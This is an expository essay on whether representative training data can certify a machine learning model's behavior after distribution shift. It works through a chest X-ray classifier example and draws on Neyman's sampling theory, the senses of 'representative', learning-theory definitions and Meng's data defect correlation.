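# Can representative training data certify a model's behavior after deployment conditions change?

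## What certifying a model's behavior would require

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples instead of programming its rules by hand. When people ask whether the examples justify trusting such a model, developers often answer that the training data are representative, meaning that they are a fair stand-in for the cases the model will handle. But conditions of use change. Hospitals buy new scanners, diseases become more or less common, and a product built in one place ends up in another. Determining how much representative training data can establish about a model's behavior after such a change requires both mathematics and evidence from real models.

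Suppose a company trains a classifier to label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The training data are 10,000 X-rays from hospitals A and B, labeled by radiologists there. On another 2,000 X-rays from the same two hospitals, the classifier makes 80 mistakes (4%). The company then sells it to hospital C, which contributed no X-rays, with a brochure that describes the training data as representative.

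Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a classifier on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it; random guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training sites and 0.815 on those from Indiana. One likely reason for the drop is that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, so a model could do well on the training sites by recognizing the hospital. Ranking those sites' X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

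Indiana had only 39 positive films, so the 0.815 is a rough estimate. The pooled model also did better at Indiana than models trained on either site alone (0.725 and 0.756), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Adding a second hospital may well have helped, but the test on the training hospitals was still a poor predictor of performance at Indiana. Not all models lose this much. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a chest CT model whose AUC went from 0.91 to 0.90 on outside data.

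### Distributions, error and samples

The training distribution, $P$, is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. It assigns a probability to every pair of an input $x$ (a film) and a label $y$. In the invented case, $P$ describes films and labels from hospitals A and B, in the proportions and over the months in which the company collected them. The deployment distribution, $Q$, describes the cases the model is used on, here the films from hospital C. Papers on domain adaptation, the study of adapting a model from one distribution to another, call $P$ the "source" and $Q$ the "target" (e.g. Kouw and Loog, 2018, *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*).

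A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake, and the error of a classifier $h$ is its expected loss:

$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this is the probability of a wrong label. Replacing $P$ with $Q$ gives the deployment error, which is what hospital C cares about. The deployment error also depends on the choice of loss. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classification, reports a chest X-ray model whose accuracy fell from 97.9% on its own cohort to 79.5% on outside data. On those outside films, the model still caught 99.4% of pneumonias but wrongly flagged about four in ten normal films. A loss that counts a missed pneumonia as far worse than a false alarm would make the decline look much smaller.

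Developers cannot compute either error exactly because they have only a sample of the distribution, so they average the loss over that sample. The standard theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all come from the same distribution and none carries information about another. Medical data can easily violate the independence assumption. The 112,120 NIH films came from 30,805 patients, and two films of the same chest are not independent. For that reason, Zech and colleagues kept all of a patient's NIH or Mount Sinai films on the same side of the split between training and test data.

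The hypothesis class is the set of prediction rules a learning method can choose from, such as every setting of the weights in a given neural network. A larger class has more rules that fit the training sample by luck, so the guarantees one can derive from training data depend on the size of the class.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. The joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and each textbook kind of shift changes one factor while keeping the other factor in that product fixed.

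In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Hospital C might treat older patients, so its films show more enlarged hearts, but a radiologist at any of the three hospitals would read a given film the same way. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as the common causes. Scanner changes fit the definition less well than patient changes, because a blurrier machine can make a diseased lung look clear, and the correct answer for the same image can then differ. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) therefore classes scanner changes separately. It also warns that even a pure change of population is safe only where the training data include the relevant variation. For example, if A and B never X-rayed infants, their films can't guarantee how the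 model will behave on infants.

In label-proportion shift, the share of each label changes while what each class looks like stays the same. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in films with pneumonia as in films without. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of films show pneumonia, a film with that shadow has an 84% chance of showing pneumonia. In Indiana, where 1.0% do, the chance is 9%, so the best label for the same shadow is different. A change in label proportions therefore usually changes the probability of the correct answer for a given film too, which means the kinds of shift overlap.

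Conditional shift is a change in that correct answer, or in its probability, whatever the cause. The simplest example is a film that radiologists at hospital C call pneumonia and those at hospital A would not. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that conditional shift is the main obstacle for chest X-ray models, ahead of any change in the images. They compared the original NIH labels with later relabelings of the same films and found generally poor agreement, worst for pneumonia. Their evidence is only suggestive, because they infer the cause from the fact that predictions carried over well between data sets for some diagnoses and badly for others, and they had no patient outcomes to show who was right.

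The names vary between papers. Kouw and Loog call the three kinds covariate, prior and concept shift, while Castro and colleagues use "conditional shift" for changes in how a disease appears in the body. How each kind can be detected matters more than its name. Hospital C can detect a change in its inputs by comparing its unlabeled films with those of A and B. That comparison cannot reveal a disagreement over labels, and Castro and colleagues point out that data in clinical use arrive without correct labels.

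### The parts of a certificate

Here, a certificate is a statement, derived from checkable premises, that deployment error is at most some number with some confidence. This usage follows work on "risk certificates" for neural networks, including *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020). A certificate for hospital C might be that, given certain premises, the classifier will disagree with the hospital's radiologists on at most 7% of the adult chest X-rays the hospital takes in 2027, with 95% confidence.

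Each part of the certificate limits what it claims. The behavior it covers is disagreement with radiologists, not harm to patients. The population and period exclude children and the year 2028. The error level is an upper bound on the error rate, not a prediction of it. The 95% confidence applies to the procedure that issues the certificates, which may issue a false one up to one time in twenty.

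Eighty errors in 2,000 films would support the 7% ceiling for hospitals A and B, provided the films were an i.i.d. sample of what those hospitals produce and the company had not tuned the classifier on them. Someone could check both conditions from the company's records, but neither has any bearing on the error rate at hospital C.

The more advanced certificates share this limit. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derive upper bounds on error that hold with 97.5% confidence, using the training sample instead of a separate test set. The bounds assume i.i.d. examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and an initial weighting of the possible networks chosen independently of the data. They cover only error on the distribution that produced the sample. Kouw and Loog trace the same restriction in the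 classical bounds to the underlying inequality, which limits how far a sample average can differ from its own expected value but doesn't limit the expected value under another distribution. Certifying performance at hospital C requires a further assumption connecting $Q$ to $P$.

Without that premise, hospital C may still have evidence. If the classifier has worked in five other hospitals, a buyer should trust it more, but that record doesn't set an upper limit on its error. Medical language tends to blur this distinction. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes the word "validation" as ill defined and says readers can wrongly take a validated model to be one approved for clinical use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) titled a paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

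An error ceiling is also an average, so a classifier that errs on 4% of films might err on every film from a group that makes up 4% of patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for prediction intervals, where a model gives a range that is guaranteed to contain the true value with a stated probability. A method can be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. One way to guarantee 95% within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population is to demand 99.5% overall, because a 0.5% failure rate concentrated in a tenth of the patients is a 5% failure rate there. The paper proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method does essentially better. A guarantee for each patient separately, again with no assumptions, forces intervals of infinite expected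 length wherever inputs vary continuously. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) treats this impossibility as settled. A certificate for hospital C could therefore promise at best a low overall rate of mistakes. Promising a given patient a correct reading would require strong assumptions about how films relate to disease.

### Training data, test data and behavior in use

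The company's brochure makes it easy to confuse three claims: that the training data are representative, that the test data are representative, and that the model behaves well in use. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) names the failure of each one separately. Representation bias arises in sampling the development population, evaluation bias arises in testing, and deployment bias arises when people use or interpret a system inappropriately.

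Good training data do not guarantee a good model, because the learning method may be poor, and a model trained on bad data can still turn out to be good. If hospital C drew a random sample of its own films, had its radiologists label them and counted the classifier's mistakes, it could bound the classifier's error on its current films without knowing anything about the training data. The hospital would then be certifying the classifier from the test sample, and the training data would matter only as a cause of the classifier's performance.

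Confusion arises mostly because developers usually make the test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test films represent that collection very well. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, note that a model can pass such a test and still have learned a pattern that does not hold in the intended setting, while the word "representative" suggests that somebody has checked that setting. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, states that validation inside the development setting cannot show how a model will perform in other hospitals or periods, where some loss of performance should be expected. Even a representative test set becomes less reliable if developers return to it after every revision, because they gradually fit the model to it. A good test result at hospital C would also not show what the staff do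 with the classifier's output.

### The dilemma

If the deployment distribution is the same as the one the company sampled, there is no shift, and the guarantee is the ordinary one for unchanged conditions. If the distributions differ, the training data no longer represent the cases that matter. Representativeness therefore does not seem to help a model through a change in either case.

The training and deployment distributions usually differ. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand's view that the assumption that they match is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". Castro and colleagues write that if the two distributions can differ in any way at all, a model can perform arbitrarily poorly in use, and learning from the training set is arguably pointless.

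"Equal or not" is too crude a test, because if hospital C differs only slightly from A and B, the error should rise only slightly. But somebody has to establish that the difference is slight, which takes information about hospital C that no property of the films from A and B can supply.

A better reply is that data can be representative of a broad range of conditions, of which the deployment is one. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, make this exact. They treat each hospital, or "domain", as a distribution in its own right and suppose that nature draws hospitals at random from a meta-distribution, a distribution over distributions. The aim is a classifier $h$ that keeps its error below a threshold $\tau$ at nearly every hospital so drawn:

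$$\Pr_{D \sim \text{meta-distribution}}[\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \tau] \ge 1 - \gamma$$

This requires more than a low average error. Dwork and colleagues point out that a model with an average error of 25% could be perfect at three quarters of the hospitals and always wrong at the rest. They assume that at least one rule in the hypothesis class does acceptably well at every hospital, but assume nothing else about how the hospitals resemble one another. The guarantee then depends on how many hospitals the training data covers. The invented company has thousands of films, but they come from only two hospitals, so its sample size is 2.

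Measurements from two environments give only a weak guarantee about a third. Suppose hospitals A, B and C are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that a classifier trained elsewhere has known errors at A and B. Hospital C is as likely as either of the others to have the highest error, so the larger of the two measured errors is an upper bound for C with probability only 2/3. Reaching 95% takes 19 measured hospitals, because the new one then has a 1-in-20 chance of being the worst. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) builds prediction intervals for a new environment by refitting the model with each known environment left out in turn. The same arithmetic applies, so with two known environments this method gives a finite interval only up to 2/3 confidence.

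The reply therefore escapes the dilemma only by replacing the premise that hospital C resembles A and B with the premise that it comes from the same pool. The new premise is weaker and more believable, but it is still an assumption. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) argues that a practical number of training domains reveals little about the meta-distribution, and that no method can generalize to every possible distribution, so one must assume something about future domains. In the invented case, there is reason to doubt even the weaker premise, because A and B weren't drawn at random from a list of hospitals; they were the two that agreed to share their films. And if hospital C later buys a type of scanner that no hospital in the pool has ever owned, the same dilemma arises for the sample of hospitals as arose for the sample of films.

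## What "representative" means

The company's brochure calls its training data representative, a word hospital C could take in several ways. In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected examples of its use from newspapers, the sciences and statistics, and found six senses. What a buyer can conclude from the brochure depends on which sense the company meant.

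### Six senses

Sometimes "representative" is just unsupported praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, quote the documentation for a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, which describes the set as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". The description includes no way to check this claim, so we can't conclude anything from it.

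Other writers use "representative" to mean that there were no selective forces, so nothing made some members of the population more likely than others to end up in the data. If that is true, the sample is effectively random and supports many inferences about the population. But it is rarely easy to establish, and even a slight correlation between inclusion and the quantity of interest (the "data defect correlation") can cause large errors in estimates. Most of the data set papers that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found discussing selective forces acknowledged them in their own data. One brain-imaging data set, for example, came from volunteers at a single university.

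A miniature is a sample whose proportions match the population's. It gives the right averages for the variables it matches on. For any other variable, it helps only to the extent that the variable is associated with the matched ones.

A typical case stands for a whole group, as one X-ray in a textbook stands for pneumonia. It can show what the group looks like, but not how much its members vary or how common they are. The choice of case can also reflect an ideal. Chasalow and Levy discuss *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 bestseller about Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, yet they picked one with few Black and foreign-born residents and left Black students out of a table of schoolchildren's opinions. The public still took the book as a portrait of the country.

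Coverage means that the sample includes every relevant kind of case, in whatever proportions, so we can't infer from coverage how common each kind is.

Finally, scientific writers use "representative sample" as a label for a sampling method that they describe later. Kruskal and Mosteller recommended this use, in which the term means only what the description specifies.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard counted these senses in 140 papers that introduced data sets at two leading AI conferences in 2021, NeurIPS (108 papers) and ICCV (32). Nearly all the papers described their data collection. Beyond that, coverage was the most common sense, appearing in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, while the miniature appeared in 14% and 31%. So a developer who calls data representative probably means that they are varied, but the ordinary guarantees require an i.i.d. sample, and varied data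 need not be one.

### Neyman's representative method

Early in the twentieth century, statisticians disagreed over whether a good sample is one that resembles the population or one drawn in the right way. The International Statistical Institute endorsed both ideas in Rome in 1925, the first as purposive selection and the second as random selection, as Fienberg and Tanur (1995) recount in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*. Purposive selection picks groups whose averages on known variables match those of the whole country.

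Purposive selection soon had an unusually clear test, when the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to decide which records of the 1921 census to save from destruction. They kept all the records from 29 of Italy's 214 districts, chosen so that the averages of seven characteristics would match the national averages. Those seven averages did match, but the averages of other characteristics often did not, and even the seven characteristics had a different spread of values than in the whole country. Gini and Galvani doubted that the phrase "a generally representative sample" could have a precise meaning.

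Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, answered by defining a representative method instead. Suppose a statistician wants to know some quantity $\theta$ of a population, such as average income, and computes from each possible sample $S$ an interval from $L(S)$ to $U(S)$. The method of sampling is representative if it allows intervals that are wrong no more often than some chosen rate $\alpha$:

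$$\Pr_S[\,L(S) \le \theta \le U(S)\,] \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every possible population}$$

The probability concerns repeated draws, so any one sample may still be badly off. For a survey of Polish workers, Neyman recommended drawing small districts at random from each of 113 strata, which produced a sample of 1,621 districts out of 123,383. He wrote that this advice would have been justified even if the sample had turned out badly, because he could calculate that certain results would be off by at most 4.5%, with a 1% risk that this limit was wrong.

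Such a calculation is possible because the sampler knows each unit's probability of inclusion, $\pi_i$. These probabilities need not be equal, but they must all be above zero. If unit $i$ has the value $y_i$, the statistician divides each sampled value by its $\pi_i$ and adds up the results. Unit $i$ enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts as $y_i/\pi_i$, so on average it contributes exactly $y_i$:

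$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}\Big] = \sum_i \pi_i \cdot \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_i y_i$$

This holds whatever the values are, so the method needs no assumptions about the population. The sampling plan also fixes how often any two units appear together. The statistician can use that and the sampled values to estimate how much the calculated total would vary from one draw to the next, which gives the error margin. If the company's 2,000 test films were a simple random sample, 80 mistakes would mean an error rate of 4%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. If they were whichever films the hospitals found easiest to export, the formula would still produce 0.9, but that margin would mean very little because nobody would know any film's $\pi_i$.

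The margin of error covers only accidental variation. According to the encyclopedia article *Sample Surveys*, this variation includes small, independent mistakes in coding and transcription as well as differences between households. The margin doesn't cover a fault that pushes every answer in the same direction.

Neyman objected that the accuracy of a purposive sample depends on hypotheses that only an extensive inquiry could test, such as a straight-line relation between the matched variables and the one of interest. He also compared choosing a few huge districts to staking £100 on a single bet, whereas someone who splits the money into a hundred bets can be fairly sure of losing no more than £15 or £20. Collecting thousands of films from only two hospitals is closer to making the single bet.

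### From checked to unchecked variables

People usually draw a sample to learn about something they can't look up, so they can't check whether the sample is representative on the variables that matter most. In 1930, the statistician Margaret Hogg, writing about employment surveys, argued that only a random sample lets one reason from the characteristics one has tested "to representativeness where no test is possible" (quoted in Chasalow and Levy).

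A random draw selects people without regard to any characteristic, measured or not. If the ages in a random sample match the population's, that is some evidence that the draw went as planned, and so that it didn't favor people by income or illness either. But if somebody chose the sample to make the ages match, the match is no evidence about income. Gini and Galvani ran into this problem with a sample they had chosen to match the population on seven averages.

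Agreement between parts of the same sample is also weak evidence that the sample is representative. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* uses the example of herring catches. If subsamples differ a lot, a representative sample will be hard to get, but even if they look alike, the sampler may have missed some very different material. The company's training and test films are likewise parts of the same sample.

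Random selection also has weaknesses, which lead Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, to prefer a modern form of purposive selection. A random sample can differ from the population by chance, and when people refuse to answer, the real inclusion probabilities become unknown. The US National Comorbidity Survey, a study of mental illness, was about as close to random sampling as was feasible, yet its sample was 47.5% men when the population was 49.1%. Its researchers reweighted the answers by sex and six other characteristics. A similar German survey used four characteristics and an Australian one used none, and Zhao complains that researchers rarely justify such choices. Zhao defends a model-based approach, in which researchers state which variables they think the outcome depends on and balance the sample on those, however they obtained it.

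This works without a random draw if the researchers' list of variables is right, but if the list is wrong, the error has no known limit. Zhao concedes that social scientists often study an outcome because they don't know what it depends on. I find no fault with the approach as advice for improving an imperfect sample, but it is a poor basis for a certificate because its main premise, that the list is right, is the hardest one for an inspector to check.

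No method produces a sample that matches the population on everything. Even a perfect random draw will, on average, put about 50 of 1,000 characteristics outside their 95% margins. Matching on combinations of characteristics is harder still. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics combine in about a million ways. Any combination that appears in a collection of 10,000 films makes up at least 1 in 10,000 of it, so a combination rarer than that in the population is either missing from the collection or overrepresented. If all million combinations occur in the population, more than 99% of them are that rare. Chasalow and Levy add that a perfect miniature would have to contain a perfect miniature of itself, and so on endlessly. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a project to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The project could balance only one attribute at a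 time because combining attributes left too few pictures in each group.

### Miniature against coverage

Suppose 95% of a hospital's chest X-rays show adults and 5% show children, and the budget allows for labeling 1,000 X-rays. A miniature would have 950 X-rays of adults and 50 of children, while a coverage sample might have 500 of each.

In testing, suppose a finished classifier errs on 4% of adults' films and 30% of children's, or 5.3% of all films. The miniature gives about the right overall figure directly. The coverage sample gives about 17% until the tester weights the two groups 95 to 5. Its overall margin of error is then slightly wider than the miniature's (1.6 points instead of 1.3), but its margin for children is much narrower (4 points instead of 13). The tester can also reweight the coverage sample for a hospital where 30% of the films show children, which gives an overall error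 rate of 11.8%, provided the error rate within each group stays the same.

For training, suppose for illustration that the error rate in a group is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ training films from that group, and that films of adults teach the model nothing about children. The miniature then gives error rates of 3.2% on adults and 14.1% on children, or 3.8% overall. The coverage sample gives 4.5% on both. The miniature is better as long as children make up less than about 11% of the films the model is used on. If they make up half, the miniature's error is 8.7%, nearly double that of the coverage sample. The miniature isn't quite the best choice for the original hospital either, because training on 877 films of adults and 123 of children would bring the overall error down to 3.7%.

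Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard made a similar comparison with real data from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine characteristics, including age, education, race and hours worked. In each of five rounds, they trained on either 156,532 Californians or a sample of 31,306 of them, and tested on another 39,133. They drew the miniature at random from 54 groups defined by age, sex and race, in proportion to each group's size. They built coverage samples using either density sampling, which favors people who have few close neighbors in the data, or a determinantal point process (DPP), which favors sets of people whose characteristics differ from one another.

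| Training data | Mean squared error in California | Disparity in predicted income, White and Native American | Racial diversity of sample (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 people | 0.7912 | 0.229 | not reported |
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.240 | 1.18 |
| Density sample | 0.8321 | 0.164 | 1.82 |
| DPP sample | 0.7989 | 0.214 | 1.94 |

In California, the model trained on the miniature did practically as well as one trained on five times as much data, while the model trained on the density sample had an error about 5% higher. Outside California, the density-sample model did better than the miniature model in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4%. When the task was to classify incomes as above or below $50,000, it did better in 43. Training on Massachusetts instead of California gave the same pattern.

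The miniature also supports Hogg's argument. The researchers did not match it on hours worked, but because they drew randomly within each group, its distribution of hours was still very close to that of the full data (a distance of 0.066, against 3.709 for the density sample).

This is evidence that coverage can help under a shift, but the shift was fairly mild, since people in all the states answered the same questionnaire in the same year. A linear rule with so few inputs can't fit everyone, so the choice of sample largely determines whom it fits best. A more flexible model might behave differently. There is also more than one kind of coverage. The DPP sample was the most racially diverse, but the density sample reduced the disparity in predictions far more. Because that disparity concerns the spread of predicted incomes, reducing it does not show that the predictions for Native Americans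 became more accurate.

### The learning-theory definition

Learning theorists have a definition of their own. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David call a sample $S$ $\varepsilon$-representative if every rule $h$ in the hypothesis class $H$ has a sample error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error:

$$|\mathrm{err}_S(h) - \mathrm{err}_P(h)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } h \in H$$

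Here $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ is the average loss over the sample. If the condition holds, the rule with the lowest sample error is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best rule in the class. The sample does not have to resemble the population in any other respect.

Whether a sample is representative depends on the class of rules. Suppose 5% of films in the training distribution show pneumonia, half of the patients are women, and the disease is equally common in both sexes. The sample contains only men, 4% of them with pneumonia. If the class consists of the two rules "always pneumonia" and "never pneumonia", each rule's sample error differs from its true error by one percentage point, so the sample is 0.01-representative even though it contains no women. Now add the rule "pneumonia in every woman and no man". Its sample error is 4% but its true error is 50%, so the sample is no longer 0.01-representative.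 The class of all possible rules includes one that is right on every film in the sample and wrong on every other film, so no realistic sample is usefully representative for that class.

The gap also depends on the loss and the distribution, even when the sample of films stays the same. If a missed pneumonia has a loss of 20 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the gap for "never pneumonia" grows from 0.01 to 0.2. With the original loss, the gap is 0.16 at a hospital where 20% of films show pneumonia.

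Nobody can check directly whether a sample meets the definition, because the true errors are unknown. The statistician Alan Stuart called a similar problem the central paradox of sampling, that one can't tell by examining a sample whether it is free of selection bias. (A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog quotes the passage.) Theorists therefore prove that independent random samples are $\varepsilon$-representative with high probability, for classes that are not too rich. As with Neyman, the confidence comes from the sampling method.

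### The epidemiologists' dispute

Neyman allowed an exception to random selection when the goal is to learn how $y$ changes with $x$. Deliberately choosing individuals with widely varying $x$ can then give a more precise answer. In a straight-line fit with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimated slope is $\sigma^2 / \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$, which shrinks as the $x$ values spread out.

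Some epidemiologists go much further. In 2013 Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch published "Why representativeness should be avoided". As Chasalow and Levy describe it, this side accepts that opinion polls and public health applications may need representativeness, but holds that "it is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study", because scientific studies look for causes. If a drug halves everyone's risk of death, a careful comparison among any group of volunteers can show that.

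The *International Journal of Epidemiology* published several replies. Richiardi, Pizzi and Pearce largely agreed in "Representativeness is usually not necessary and often should be avoided". Ebrahim and Davey Smith asked "Should we always deliberately be non-representative?" and defended the scientific value of descriptive epidemiology, the study of how common diseases are and in whom. Nohr and Olsen asked whether it was time to move on after 40 years of debate. They also pointed out that representativeness is specific to a time and place, and so is always historical.

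The need for a representative sample depends mainly on whether the relationship under study is the same in everyone. Psychologists have a similar argument about relying on Western students. Zhao cites the economist Gächter, who defends student samples for testing theories meant to apply to all people, and critics who point to findings that differ between cultures. Even when a causal effect is universal, a representative sample still helps to estimate how large the benefit would be in a given population. Suppose the drug halves the risk of death, which is otherwise 2% in the young and 20% in the old. A trial in which 90% of the patients are young will find 1.9 fewer deaths per 100 people, but in a population that is half old, the drug would prevent 5.5 per 100.

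I think Rothman's side is right about experiments that isolate a cause, but that doesn't help the company much, because an ordinary classifier learns whatever correlations help it predict. The pneumonia model, for example, could do well by recognizing the hospital, without isolating any cause.

### Representative of what?

Gelman doubts that a formal definition of a representative sample exists, and says that whether a sample is representative depends on its use. A claim that a sample is representative is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population, the variables and the purpose. The 29 Italian districts matched Italy on seven averages but not on others. The density sample of Californians was worse for predicting incomes in California but mostly better elsewhere.

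Whether data are representative also depends on the time period. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing death rates from the 1870 census and other data. The insurers argued that the difference in death rates would always exist. Activists replied that figures shaped by slavery could not represent a free future, and that equal treatment was a right in any case. They won anti-discrimination laws in several Northern states. Their argument about slavery could hold even if the insurers' data were accurate when collected.

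A completed version of the company's brochure might describe the data as "a random sample of the adult chest X-rays taken at hospitals A and B in 2025, for estimating how often the classifier disagrees with those hospitals' radiologists". That description would be much less attractive to hospital C, because the sample includes none of its X-rays. A law that requires "representative" data leaves the same details open unless its text specifies them.

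## How a small selection bias spoils a large sample

A company that can't draw a random sample of films may hope to compensate by collecting more of them. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows how much this helps. The work began when an agency asked Meng whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it.

### Meng's identity

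Take a population of $N$ people, and let $y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ supports some candidate and 0 otherwise. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the data include person $i$ and 0 if they don't. The data then include $n$ people, a fraction $f = n/N$ of the population. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the plain average over all $N$ people, so that $\mathbb{E}[R] = f$. The sample mean is the total of $y$ among the included people divided by their number:

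$$\bar y_n = \frac{\sum_i R_i y_i}{\sum_i R_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Ry]}{\mathbb{E}[R]}$$

Subtracting the population mean $\bar y_N = \mathbb{E}[y]$ gives the error, which turns out to be a covariance divided by $f$:

$$\bar y_n - \bar y_N = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Ry] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{\mathbb{E}[R]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Since $R$ is always 0 or 1 and has mean $f$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Call the correlation $\rho$ and the standard deviation of $y$ in the population $\sigma_y$. Then

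$$\bar y_n - \bar y_N = \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma_y}{f} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_y$$

Here $\rho$ is the data defect correlation. The second factor depends only on the fraction of the population in the data, and the third on how much people differ. The identity follows from algebra, so it holds for any data set, random or not, as long as the recorded values are accurate.

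Suppose half of all voters support a candidate, and 0.95% of supporters answer a poll but 1.05% of other voters do. Then $f$ is 0.01, $\rho$ is about −0.005 and $\sigma_y$ is 0.5. The error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or −2.5 percentage points, so the candidate's support in the poll is 47.5%.

### Effective sample size

How many randomly chosen people would give an equally good estimate? A simple random sample of $m$ people has an expected squared error of about $\sigma_y^2/m$ if $m$ is a small part of the population. By the identity, the squared error of the poll is $\rho^2\,\frac{1-f}{f}\,\sigma_y^2$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective sample size:

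$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}$$

Meng shows that the exact value never exceeds the formula's result. For $f = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.005$, the formula gives 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400.

A poll of 1% of the Americans eligible to vote in 2016 would include 2.3 million people. The usual formula would give it a margin of error of less than 0.07 percentage points, but its actual error is 2.5 points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way a larger biased sample makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

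The number of people in the poll appears in the formula only through $f$. Random selection avoids the problem by making $\rho$ tiny in a large population, where the average of $\rho^2$ is $1/(N-1)$. With 231.6 million eligible voters, a random sample has a typical $\rho$ of about 0.00007. A correlation of 0.005 is 76 times as large, so the poll's error is 76 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size.

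A correlation of 0.005 is a more substantial bias than it sounds. When 1% of an evenly divided population responds, $\rho$ can't exceed about 0.1, even if only one side answers. In the example, supporters are roughly 10% less likely to respond than other voters. If that difference were a tenth as large, the 2.3 million responses would still be worth only 40,000 random ones.

Size does help once the data cover most of the population. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a random survey of 1% of it, in which 60% of those sampled respond. The records give the better estimate unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only half the population, that factor falls to 13.

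### Three cases with known answers

Researchers can calculate $\rho$ when somebody later counts the whole population, as in an election. Meng used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people about the 2016 US presidential election. Public records confirmed that 35,829 of them had voted. Meng compared these voters' answers with the result in each state and solved the identity for $\rho$. The calculation left out the survey's weights to measure the bias in the raw sample. The correlations centered on zero for Clinton's supporters, but were negative almost everywhere for Trump's and averaged about −0.005. The error in Trump's share, measured in random-sampling standard errors, grew with the size of the state nearly as fast as a constant $\rho$ would imply. The usual 95% intervals contained Trump's actual share only in Hawaii, Vermont and Washington, D.C.

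The poll of 2.3 million is a thought experiment. Meng imagines combining all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign and applies the correlation from this one survey. The errors in the real survey did follow the predicted pattern.

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues (2021) applied the identity to three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared the answers from January to May 2021 with the count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

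| Survey | How it found respondents | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by mail, with tablets for people who had no internet | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

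In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were less informative than 10 random responses would have been. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

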